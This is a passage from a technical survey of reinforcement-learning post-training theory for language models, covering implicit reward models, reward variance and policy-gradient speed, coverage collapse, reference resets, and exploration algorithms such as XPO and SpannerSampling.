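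A theorem for one-token responses shows an extreme case. Suppose training changes only the last layer, which has a separate set of weights for each token. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities depends only on the weights of those two tokens, because the normalising sum cancels. Training on a comparison of "yes" with "no" therefore never changes the relative reward of "sure" and "never", and the implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens it hasn't seen. An ordinary reward model can rank unseen tokens correctly if their representations resemble those of the tokens it was trained on.

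Razin and colleagues trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. Both kinds were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the ordinary models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Both had fitted the training data perfectly, so a policy class that is too small can't explain the difference. The equivalence theorems are about the best functions in each class, but many functions fit a finite dataset equally well, and gradient descent leads to different ones for the two kinds of model.

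The results were less extreme with ordinary preference data. Across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, ordinary reward models were usually more accurate than implicit ones on new responses of the same kind and on paraphrased or translated responses. The implicit reward models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for these models.

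## How fast does policy gradient improve the policy?

Most of the results so far assume that training finds the best policy available. Developers approach that policy through many small policy-gradient updates. The number of updates they need depends on how often the policy already writes the better responses and how far apart the reward model scores the responses that the policy usually writes.

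### Expected reward is not concave

A function is concave if its value halfway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points. Gradient ascent works well on concave functions because a small gradient then means little is left to gain nearby. Expected reward is not a concave function of softmax parameters, even for a tabular policy with one prompt and two responses.

Suppose a softmax policy chooses between a right response with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, and let z be the right response's logit minus the wrong one's. The expected reward is the logistic function σ(z), which is not concave. At z = −2 it is 0.119, which is less than 0.259, the average of its values at z = −4 (0.018) and z = 0 (0.5). When z is very negative, the expected reward could still rise by almost 1, but its gradient is close to zero, so policy gradient improves the policy slowly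 at first.

For any tabular policy, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the logit of response y is

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average reward.

A response therefore has little influence on the update if it is rare, however good it is, or if it is common but its reward is close to the average. In the two-response example, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, raising the probability of the right response from 1% to 50% takes about 54 units of time, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Starting from 0.01%, it takes about 5,000.

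Concavity fails when an objective averages rewards over probabilities that come from a softmax. Neither the softmax nor the averaging is enough to cause this alone. The logarithm of a softmax probability is concave in the logits, so fine-tuning the same policy on example answers is an easy problem. The KL-penalised objective, which does average rewards, is concave in the response probabilities themselves.

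Training can still reach the optimum. If y* is the best response, its own derivative is π(y*) · (r(y*) − r̄), so the whole gradient is at least that large. Rearranging gives

r(y*) − r̄ ≤ ‖gradient‖ / π(y*).

With infinitely small steps, the expected reward rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. The shortfall after time t is therefore at most 1/(p² t), where p is the lowest probability the policy gives to y* during training.

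*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces inequalities of this kind to classical convergence proofs for tabular policies with exact gradients, including those of Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2021) and Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020). Some of these guarantees assume that training starts from a uniform policy, which for text would give each response a probability below 10^(−450). Others contain a quantity like p, which depends on the whole path of training and is unknown in advance.

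### Reward variance limits the speed

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues study reward variance, which developers can estimate before training. For a given prompt, it is the variance of the fitted reward r̂ over responses sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two independently sampled responses. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the variance is A(1 − A), where A is the policy's accuracy on that prompt.

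For a tabular policy, summing the squares of the derivatives above shows that the gradient's norm is at most the standard deviation of the reward. For a general autoregressive policy, Razin and colleagues split the responses into two groups. Responses with rewards within c of the average contribute an amount proportional to c. By Chebyshev's inequality, the rest have a total probability of at most the variance divided by c², which limits their contribution. Choosing c to balance the two contributions bounds the gradient's norm by a constant times (variance)^(1/3).

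A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training is slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the variance itself can grow only at a rate proportional to (variance)^(4/3), so a low variance stays low for a long time. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least

c · (variance)^(−1/3) / (H² G²).

Here the variance is computed under the initial policy and averaged over the training prompts, and H is the response length. G is the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can change the logits, and c depends on the desired gain and on β. The bound applies to gains in both the true and the fitted reward, and to prompts outside the training set. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer. For tabular policies the exponent is −1/2, so the same drop in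 variance makes the minimum time about 32 times longer.

The weaker exponent for networks seems to come from the method of proof. The gradient is the average of (r̂ − its mean) multiplied by the gradient of log π, whose length is at most 2HG. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gradient's length is at most 2HG times the standard deviation of r̂. With this bound, the rest of the proof gives an exponent of −1/2 for networks too. No stronger power is possible in general, because dividing every reward by k divides the variance by k² and, without a KL penalty, makes training exactly k times slower.

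Low variance is harmless when, as in that example, every reward has been divided by the same k, because developers can multiply the rewards by k to undo it. It is harder to fix when the reward model uses its whole range but gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write. The true gradient is then tiny and can be much smaller than the sampling noise. Multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise as well, and in preliminary experiments Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results. In principle, the bound could loosen if the network's logits became much more sensitive to its parameters during training, which would increase G.

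### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and variance depends on the gaps between them, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

Razin and colleagues prove a separation theorem for tabular policies. For any initial policy and any length of time, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which policy gradient takes longer than that to raise the true reward by a given amount. With another reward model, which ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly, policy gradient achieves the same gain in a time of order 1/π(y), where π(y) is the initial probability of some good response y. This second model gives y a high score and all other responses much lower scores, in the wrong order.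 With 1,000 possible responses, it ranks only about 0.2% of pairs correctly.

The proof that training is slow needs only an upper bound on the gradient, and such bounds exist for any network. The proof that it is fast has to show that training never stalls, even though the objective is non-concave. This is possible in the tabular case because the logit of y rises while the logits of the low-scoring responses fall. The probability of y therefore grows at a rate of at least a constant times its square until the goal is near, and integrating this gives the time of order 1/π(y). In a network, the same update can raise other logits too because parameters are shared, and no comparable inequality is available.

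Exact gradients matter for the same reason. If y has a probability of one in a million, an exact gradient includes y's small contribution from the first step. A batch of 1,000 sampled responses would not contain y 99.9% of the time.

The fast half of the theorem also requires a KL penalty so small that, in effect, it covers training without one. Suppose the average true reward is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, the goal is to raise it by 0.2, and y has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%. For responses of 100 tokens, β must then be below about 0.000000015, because the theorem's limit on β shrinks with the logarithm of the smallest response probability.

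A second theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to a good response A, and another only to a good response B. A policy that often writes A and almost never writes B learns quickly from the first and slowly from the second, while a policy that favours B does the reverse. This is true even if both policies start with the same average true reward. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't account for this dependence.

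The problem is specific to gradient-based training. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so Razin and colleagues can prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### The test on Pythia

To see whether the effect occurs in real networks, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on example answers and then trained it by policy gradient on prompts from UltraFeedback. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts for which the compared responses came from Pythia. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between true rewards while keeping their order. They put all the scores on a common scale.

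| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

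After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance across the six models. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on Pythia's own responses and −0.51 when it was measured on UltraFeedback's. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

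The negative correlations are weak evidence about how much accuracy matters among ordinary reward models. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's responses fall together among the five trained models, so their effects can't be told apart there. Only the artificial sixth model separates the two, and it also lowers the correlation with accuracy. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship can differ with another set of reward models. The experiment is still good evidence that low variance can slow training despite perfect accuracy.

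The less accurate reward models lost their advantage with longer training. Under these models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy exploited their errors. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but not on Pythia's were especially prone to this. Policies trained with accurate models also reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence from the initial policy.

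Razin and colleagues repeated the test with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama models. Which reward model increased the true reward most depended on the language model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in fitted reward, but the true reward rose less because the reward model was too inaccurate.

### Coverage can collapse during training

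These results concern reward variance at the start of training. Huang and colleagues show that training can begin with high reward variance and still become extremely slow, because the policy stops generating the best responses.

They measure this with response coverage,

C(π) = E[ 1 / π(Y*_x | x) ],

where Y*_x is the set of responses to prompt x with the highest reward. It is the average number of responses one must draw from π to see an optimal one, so a lower number is better. Unlike C_cov, it averages over prompts instead of taking the worst one, and it can change during training because it describes the current policy.

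The counterexample has one prompt and a tabular policy. Choose a target accuracy ε of at most 1/64.

| Response | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε bad responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The base model's coverage coefficient is 6, so best-of-N with 50 draws would miss the best response only about once in 9,000 tries. The reward variance is also high (about 0.24 for ε = 0.01).

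Policy gradient nevertheless starts by increasing the runner-up's logit faster than the best response's. For ε = 0.01 the average reward is 0.49, so the derivative is (1/6) · 0.51 = 0.085 for the logit of the best response and (1/3) · 0.48 = 0.16 for that of the runner-up. The runner-up gains faster because it is twice as common, and it gains faster still as it becomes more common. Expected reward keeps rising as probability moves from the bad responses, mostly to the runner-up. Eventually the policy produces the runner-up almost every time. The derivative for the best response is then very small, because that response has a tiny probability and is only 3ε better than the average.

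Huang and colleagues prove that before the policy settles within ε of the optimum, its coverage cost must reach exp(Θ(1/√ε)), so the logarithm of that cost grows in proportion to 1/√ε. The proof uses exact gradients and holds for every KL weight. The table gives the explicit lower bounds, along with the number of steps at the largest learning rate the theorem allows.

| ε | Peak coverage cost with a KL penalty | Steps with a KL penalty | Steps without a penalty |
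|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 390 | 680 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 0.0001 | 10 billion | 57 billion | about 10^270 |

At ε = 0.01 the bounds for penalised training are uninformative, since the base model's coverage cost is already 6. The collapse is severe only when ε is very small, and a policy stuck on the runner-up then loses only 3ε in reward. The theorem shows that a good starting model doesn't guarantee fast convergence to the exact optimum, but it doesn't show that policy gradient falls far short of the optimal reward.

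Huang and colleagues also ran an example with a larger gap, in which the runner-up earns 0.8 and the base model writes the best response one time in 16. Training with a fixed reference again plateaued for a long time and took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

This result is consistent with the classical bound of 1/(p² t), because p can become exponentially small even when the initial policy produces the best response one time in six. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier lower bounds either grew as the best response became rarer under the initial policy or relied on another difficulty, such as sampling noise or decisions over several steps.

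The probability of an optimal response can collapse while expected reward rises only if rewards have at least three levels or prompts share parameters. With a right-or-wrong reward and one prompt, that probability equals the expected reward, so one can't fall while the other rises. A tabular policy has separate parameters for each prompt, so adding prompts doesn't change this. In a network, prompts share parameters, so average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some prompts falls.

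*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) reports a related failure when Qwen3-1.7B was trained with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics problems it rarely solved. The model's successes were concentrated on a few problems, and ordinary training collapsed towards those. Sampling makes this worse than the exact-gradient theory suggests. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight responses has a 99.2% chance of containing no success, in which case it gives no signal about that problem.

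A common remedy is to give the model hints during training so that it succeeds more often, and in Kim and Barke's experiment this delayed or prevented the collapse. Hints also change the objective unless developers correct for them. If hints raise the frequency of one right answer from 1% to 10% and lower that of another from 4% to 2%, uncorrected training in effect gives the first a reward of 10 and the second a reward of 0.5.

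### Why a fixed reference doesn't prevent the collapse

The policy can get within ε of the optimum only if the KL penalty towards the base model is weak, which limits how much the penalty can protect the best response. The base model writes the best response one time in six, half as often as the runner-up, and the policy has to write it at least twice as often as the runner-up. Tilting multiplies the odds between the two responses by exp(3ε/β), which must therefore be at least 4, so β can be at most about 2.2ε. With a larger β, the policy never settles within ε of the optimum, and the theorem holds only trivially, because the required number of steps is infinite.

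At such a small β, the KL penalty for abandoning the best response is almost zero. Removing that response from the base model altogether produces a KL divergence of log(6/5), or about 0.18, so with ε = 0.0001 the penalty is about 0.00004.

The penalty helps the best response recover once it has become extremely rare, because the log-ratio then grows. If the response's probability has fallen to 10^(−10), the penalty raises its advantage over the runner-up from 0.0003 to about 0.005. But the gradient multiplies this advantage by 10^(−10), so recovery is still very slow.

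### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues propose a strong penalty towards a reference that moves. In each round of their method, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, the current policy π_t becomes the new reference, and training aims for the tilted policy proportional to π_t(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). If every round reaches its target exactly, the policy after t rounds is

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(t · r(x, y)/β),

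where π_ref is still the original base model. Its expected reward is within β · log(C(π_ref)) / t of the highest possible.

This is also the target policy for a single round with a penalty weight of β/t, so resets change the intermediate policies but not the final target. Tilting multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor that depends only on their rewards. In the counterexample, each round therefore moves the odds slightly towards the best response and improves coverage, whereas plain policy gradient moved the odds towards the runner-up.

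Natural policy gradient also produces an exact tilt for tabular policies. Razin and colleagues note that it would fix the flat objective in theory, but requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. For 7 billion parameters, that matrix has about 5 × 10^19 entries. Approximate Policy Mirror Descent instead approximates each tilt with ordinary gradient steps. Each tilt is easier to approximate than one large tilt because a strong penalty keeps the target close to the current policy.

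In the example with a runner-up worth 0.8, resetting the reference every 100 steps cut the time to reach 0.99 from 7,364 steps to 2,911, and resetting every 10 steps cut it to 520.

Errors can accumulate over the rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, the final policy is still within β · log(2C(π_ref)) / T of the optimum if each round ends within a KL divergence of

1 / ( 64 · C(π_ref) · T² · log(eT) )

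from its target. On most prompts, every policy along the way also writes optimal responses at least half as often as the base model. For C(π_ref) = 6, β = 1 and ε = 0.001, this means about 2,500 rounds, each accurate to within 5 × 10^(−11), and "most prompts" means at least 83%.

This theory assumes that the learner sees true rewards, so it leaves out a risk of resets. After 2,500 rounds with β = 1, the penalties together keep the policy near the base model only as strongly as a fixed penalty with β = 0.0004 would. A policy trained on a fitted reward can therefore drift far enough to exploit the reward's errors, even though each round's penalty looks strong.

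### What the guarantees cover

The theorem about accumulated errors applies to any policy class, but it assumes that each round succeeds. Huang and colleagues prove that rounds succeed with a limited number of samples and gradient steps, but their proof covers only sequence-level linear softmax policies with a reward that is linear in the same features. When β equals B, a bound on the size of the rewards, the current policy's probabilities stay within constant factors of those of the reference and the target. In that region the objective behaves almost like a concave function, so gradient ascent makes steady progress.

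The choice of objective also matters. For this class, log-ratios are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term, which cancels in comparisons, as in DPO. Fitting differences in log-ratios to differences in reward by least squares is therefore a convex problem, but maximising expected reward is not. The table compares three methods that reset the reference. It omits logarithmic factors, and C stands for C(π_ref).

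| Method | What each round does | Shape of the problem | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | Maximises reward minus the KL penalty | Nearly concave close to the reference | C B³ / ε³ |
| Kimi-style regression | Fits log-ratios to reward minus average reward | Convex, with a slightly wrong target | C^(5/4) B^(7/2) / ε^(7/2) |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | Fits differences in log-ratios to differences in reward | Convex, with the right target | C B³ / ε³ |

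The Kimi-style method, named after the language models that Moonshot AI trained with it, needs more steps because the average reward only approximates the correct normalising term. A stronger penalty reduces the resulting error but requires more rounds.

These polynomial bounds are still large. Ignoring constants, the upper bound for PPO with resets in the counterexample with a KL penalty is smaller than the lower bound for a fixed reference only when ε is under about 0.00006. The toy runs are better evidence that resets help at ordinary accuracies.

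For general policy classes, Huang and colleagues bound only the number of samples. They analyse PPO with clipping, which caps the ratio between new and old probabilities so that a few large ratios can't dominate the estimate. The result assumes that the policy class contains every round's target and that some optimiser finds a nearly optimal policy in each round, both of which are hard to guarantee for a transformer.

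Several developers already reset the reference during training, including DeepSeek for R1 and the team behind ProRL, a method for long reinforcement-learning runs. Huang and colleagues offer their theory as a reason why this helps. They also note that the theory calls for a strong KL penalty and enough gradient steps to nearly solve each round, whereas developers commonly take only one to four steps before collecting new responses, and some omit the penalty.

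## How good must the base model be at the start?

Policy gradient learns only from responses that it samples, so it improves slowly when the base model rarely writes a good one. A more deliberate search for good responses might do better, but the labels and samples it needs have to be counted separately. Labels are rewards or comparisons, which may come from a paid annotator or from a program that takes hours to check a proof. Samples are responses drawn from a model, whether or not anyone labels them. An algorithm can succeed with few labels even if the base model is poor, but it may still need an enormous number of samples.

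### Few labels with any base model

Online DPO collects comparisons of the current policy's responses, but nothing encourages the policy to try new ones. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can fail even when there are only two possible responses. If the base model almost never writes the better one, there is a sizeable chance that every policy in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds has a J_β at least 1/8 below the optimum. For β = 0.01 that is about 134,000 rounds, although comparing the two responses directly would identify the better one far sooner.

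Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round the current policy writes one response and π_ref writes the other. The next policy minimises

DPO loss + κ · Σ log π(ỹ|x), with the sum over the responses ỹ that π_ref wrote.

The constant κ is positive, so the new term favours policies that shift probability from these familiar responses to others. In the identity behind DPO, β times a response's log-ratio equals its reward minus β log Z(x), where β log Z(x) is the highest J_β that any policy could reach on the prompt. Lowering the probability of familiar responses without changing their rewards therefore means assuming a higher β log Z(x), which is a form of optimism, as if much better responses existed elsewhere. The policy then generates some of those other responses, and the annotators' choices show whether the assumption was right.

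Xie and colleagues prove that XPO reaches a regret of ε with a number of comparisons that grows as

C(Π) · exp(4R_max) · log|Π| / ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for the range of the policies' log-ratios. The class Π has to contain π*. For a single prompt, the coverability C(Π) is a sum over all responses of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to that response. It is at most 2 when there are two responses, however rarely π_ref writes one of them. For a class of N policies it is at most N, but for a tabular class that allows every distribution it is the number of possible responses, which makes the guarantee useless for text.

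The factor exp(4R_max) is about 55 when R_max = 1 and about 485 million when R_max = 5. Xie and colleagues consider such an exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, but Chen and colleagues later avoided it with a method that repeatedly replaces the opponent.

The theorem also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the new loss. The extra term makes the loss non-convex even for linear softmax policies, for which the ordinary DPO loss is convex, so finding the minimum may be very slow.

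### Why samples depend on coverage

Foster and colleagues measure computation by the number of samples. Their learner can draw responses from π_ref or from any other policy in the sequence-level linear softmax class, and it sees the features of a response only after drawing it. Suppose R_max = 1 and there are at least 1/β³ features. They prove that any algorithm that works on all such problems must either label at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of order

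min{ C_cov, exp(1/(2β)) }.

They summarise the bound as min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}, which equals C_cov because C_cov can't exceed exp(R_max/β). The formal theorem has half that exponent, R_max/(2β). If R_max = 1, and ignoring constants, it guarantees only that about 148 samples are needed at β = 0.1, but about 70 billion at β = 0.02 if C_cov is that high.

The proof uses a single prompt with one good response that the learner must find. The base model π_ref almost never generates this response, and neither does any other policy in the class unless its parameters point almost exactly in the direction of θ*. The learner can either search through directions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of features, or sample from π_ref until it draws the good response, which takes about C_cov draws.

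This bound applies only to learners that find responses by sampling them whole from these policies. If a person can write a good answer, developers can fine-tune the model on it without searching for one.

### Many samples, few labels

SpannerSampling, an algorithm by Foster and colleagues, needs few labels and a number of samples proportional to C_cov. It begins by drawing many pairs of responses from π_ref. It obtains rewards for a pair only if the difference between the two feature vectors points in a direction that the labelled pairs don't yet cover well. Because there are only d features, the algorithm soon runs out of new directions, so the number of labels stays limited however many pairs it draws.

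In the next phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits a linear reward to its labels, tilts π_ref by that reward, and labels a response from the resulting policy. When a response's features are still poorly covered, it sets the estimated reward advantage to zero. This keeps errors in the fitted reward from shifting the policy toward responses that are extremely rare under π_ref. The algorithm can then sample from the tilted policy by drawing from π_ref and accepting each draw with a probability that rises with its fitted reward, which takes about C_cov draws per accepted response.

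Up to logarithmic factors, the totals are

labels: R_max² d² / (β · min{ε, β}), and samples: C_cov · (R_max²/β²) · labels².

With d = 10, R_max = 1, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 100,000 labels and 10¹² × C_cov samples. The algorithm therefore matches the lower bound only in how the number of samples depends on coverage. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the other factors can be smaller. Even after training, the policy needs about C_cov draws from the base model for every response.

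Choosing informative responses by their features can help in practice too. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses a model's internal representations to look for novel responses and finds this beats random sampling from the base model for most combinations of model and task.

### Exploring only with policies from the class

XPO and online DPO explore more simply, by minimising a loss over the policy class, drawing a response from the resulting policy, and getting a label for it. Foster and colleagues call such algorithms proper. For linear softmax policies, SpannerSampling achieves both a modest number of labels and a reasonable running time, but they prove that no proper algorithm can guarantee both, even if time polynomial in exp(1/β) counts as reasonable.

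The proof assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use random numbers. In one such problem, the goal is to assign values to true-or-false variables so that as many conditions as possible are met, where each condition requires a few of the variables to have particular values. The proof turns each condition into a response and each assignment into a setting of the policy's parameters. Unless the assignment meets many conditions, the policy almost always writes an empty response, which reveals nothing about the reward. Finding a policy worth sampling from is therefore as hard as solving the logic problem.

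SpannerSampling avoids this by drawing many responses from π_ref and labelling only the informative ones. A proper algorithm has to label every response it draws, so it uses nearly all its labels on the empty response.

So if the conjecture is true, no one can run XPO efficiently on every linear softmax problem. The theorem doesn't show that XPO is slow on typical problems, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of policy. Foster and colleagues ask whether a different regulariser might produce policies that explore better.

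### Coverage token by token

So far the learner has sampled complete responses, but a language model can also continue any partial response, which may take much less computation. Foster and colleagues define token-level coverage as the largest value of π*(v|s)/π_ref(v|s) over all prefixes s and next tokens v. Suppose the base model picks each of H binary tokens by a fair coin flip, and the best policy always writes 1. The best policy is twice as likely as the base model to write 1 at each step, so token-level coverage is 2, but it is 2^H times as likely to produce the whole response.

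A gap this large requires a weak KL penalty or large rewards, because C_cov is at most exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1, C_cov can reach 2^100 for a 100-token response only if β is below about 0.014.

Foster and colleagues also give a token-level version of their algorithm, which works backwards from the last token. At each position it fits a softmax policy and collects a small set of informative prefixes that it can return to. The numbers of labels and samples it needs are polynomial in H, d, 1/ε and token-level coverage, but the exponents are much larger than for SpannerSampling, and they regard the result as a proof of concept. These requirements don't depend on the size of the vocabulary, so a "token" can also be a longer step, such as a lemma in a proof.

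The guarantee requires the token-level linear softmax class to contain π*. This condition can fail even when the reward is linear and the sequence-level class contains π*, as in the earlier two-token example. SpannerSampling still works on an autoregressive base model in that case, but the computation it needs is proportional to C_cov.

### When each prompt has one right answer

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse a method much closer to what developers use. Their policy gives token v after prefix s a probability proportional to exp(⟨w, φ(s, v)⟩), with one parameter vector w for all positions. Each prompt has a single right response of N tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of k tokens, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other. There is no KL penalty. The margin condition requires some w* of length 1 to satisfy

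⟨w*, φ(s, right token)⟩ ≥ ⟨w*, φ(s, v)⟩ + γ

for every wrong token v, whenever all the tokens so far are right. The feature vectors have length at most 1.

Training changes w only after a right response, and it moves w in the direction that makes that response more likely. For each prompt, the current policy answers first. If it is wrong, the learner draws further responses, half of them from the base model and half uniformly at random, until one is right or it reaches a limit. If the base model gives the right response a probability of at least α, then an average error of ε takes about

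(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, up to logarithmic factors.

The two terms add instead of multiplying because the extra draws are needed only after mistakes. Under the margin condition, the current policy makes about 1/γ² mistakes over the run, and each requires about 1/α further queries. The run covers about 1/(εγ²) prompts, and each needs one query to check the policy's own answer. With γ = 0.1 and α = ε = 0.01, the total is around 20,000 queries. A learner limited to one query per prompt would need about a million. Both results use a learning rate that shrinks when the gradient is large, because a constant rate adds a factor of N to the one-query-per-prompt bound.

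The base model's success rate usually varies between prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore define the likelihood quantile Q(ε), which is roughly the base model's success rate on a prompt that is easier than a fraction ε of all prompts. To bring the average error down to ε, the learner needs about

( min{1/Q(ε), k^N} + 1/ε ) / γ²

reward queries. Suppose the base model is right half the time on 95% of prompts and is no better than random guessing on the other 5%. Then Q(0.1) is 0.5, and with γ = 0.1 an error of 10% takes about 1,200 queries. But Q(0.01) is k^(−N), so an error of 1% may take a number of queries exponential in the length of the response. C_cov, which takes the worst prompt, would rate this base model as hopeless for both goals.

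No other algorithm that uses only the base model and a reward for the final answer can do much better in the worst case. More pre-training doesn't avoid the problem either. Any pre-training method can leave Q(ε) at k^(−N) if it has fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, and with many more than that, supervised training alone already brings the error down to ε.

In this model, post-training either takes an extremely large number of attempts or is hardly needed. But that conclusion is about the hardest data distributions, and real base models often have a success rate α of a few per cent on many problems, which keeps 1/α small enough to be practical.

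### Rewards for each step

The number of queries no longer grows exponentially with response length if the learner can check each token as it is written, because it can keep the right tokens and redraw the wrong ones. With k = 10 possible tokens and a response of N = 20 tokens, random guessing takes about 10^20 attempts if only complete responses receive a reward, but about 200 if every token does. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that with token-level rewards, the number of queries grows in proportion to N, multiplied by at most k. The multiplier can be smaller if the base model usually gives the next right token a reasonable probability.

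They tested this on a synthetic task with 128-token responses and 32 types of prompt. After pre-training, the model's probability of giving the right response was below 10^(−12) for 4 of the 32 types. They then ran ordinary policy gradient for 4,000 steps, with 1,024 responses per step. With a reward only for complete responses, the average success rate on those four types stayed at zero and the test error levelled off. The zero success rate was to be expected, because 4 million attempts are far too few to produce a right response whose probability is below one in a trillion. With a reward for each step of the response, the success rate on the four types rose and the test error kept falling.

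They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each. The post-trained model had a higher success rate on most of the distribution, but neither model solved any of the hardest problems. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

The theory assumes that step rewards are always right and that every prompt has one acceptable response. Judging a half-finished essay or proof is much harder than comparing it with a known answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn step rewards efficiently.

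### Returning to a half-written response

Even when only the final answer is rewarded, a learner can gain a lot from choosing where the model starts writing. Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, shows this with a hidden path of H tokens. While the response stays on the path, the base model gives the correct next token a slightly higher probability than the others. After one wrong token, all next tokens are equally likely, so the model gives no further guidance.

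Suppose there are 10 tokens, the right one has a probability of 50% at each step, and the path has 50 steps. A learner that always starts from the prompt rarely gets far along the path, so it needs at least 190 trillion responses to identify the last token reliably, even if it sees the model's full next-token distribution at every point it visits. If the learner can return to a prefix, it can sample the next token 93 times, keep the most frequent one and move on to the next step. This finds the whole path with 95% probability and takes about 4,650 single-token samples.

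Rege extends the result to post-training with a KL penalty, comparing a learner that has access to prefixes with one that doesn't. Both have the same reward, objective and policy class, and the task is to find one rewarded response near the end of a hidden path. With prefix access, the learner finds the exact optimum using one reward query and on the order of H log H samples. Without that access, a learner with a fixed number of reward queries needs exponentially many samples. The reward in this construction grows in proportion to β times the response length, so sequence-level coverage is exponentially large.

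The kind of information available at a prefix can also matter. In another of Rege's examples, sampling the next token or reading the probabilities reveals the answer, but seeing only the most likely token gives no information about it.

Developers who train their own model can have it continue from any prefix, but standard GRPO samples every response from the prompt. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) proposes a variant that picks a few intermediate points and samples many continuations from each.

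Access to prefixes is not enough by itself. The hidden path is easy to follow because the base model provides a hint at every step. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves exponential lower bounds for samplers that can continue any prefix and score it with an approximate reward model. Its hard case has B options at each of T steps, and Q attempts succeed with probability at most Q/B^(2T/3). For 10 options and 30 steps, the bound is Q/10^20.

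### Coverage can improve during training

The theorems above treat coverage as a property of the base model, but an online learner samples from a policy that changes during training. Huang and colleagues showed that coverage can collapse under policy gradient. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which coverage improves.

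The analysis covers online DPO run in batches, with each new policy fitted only to the latest batch. It assumes that the policies are sequence-level linear softmax, that the policy class contains π*, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Coverage C compares how much the features vary under π* with how much they vary under the sampling policy, in the direction the sampling policy covers worst. C is calculated for the worst starting policy whose parameters lie within distance R of the target.

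If the first batch is large enough, of order C, the new policy lands closer to π*. Policies closer to π* cover it better, so the next batch tells the learner more, and the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round. To bring the error in the parameters down to ε, the learner needs about

The number of comparisons is C/ε² if they all come from the base model, and max{ R²/ε², C · log(R/ε) } if each batch comes from the current policy.

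These rates leave out logarithmic factors and the effect of dimension, and they assume that β is about 1/R. For C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, the totals are 100 million without fresh data and 250,000 with it. Fresh data thus greatly reduces the total needed for high accuracy, but the first batch still has to be large enough for the base model's coverage.

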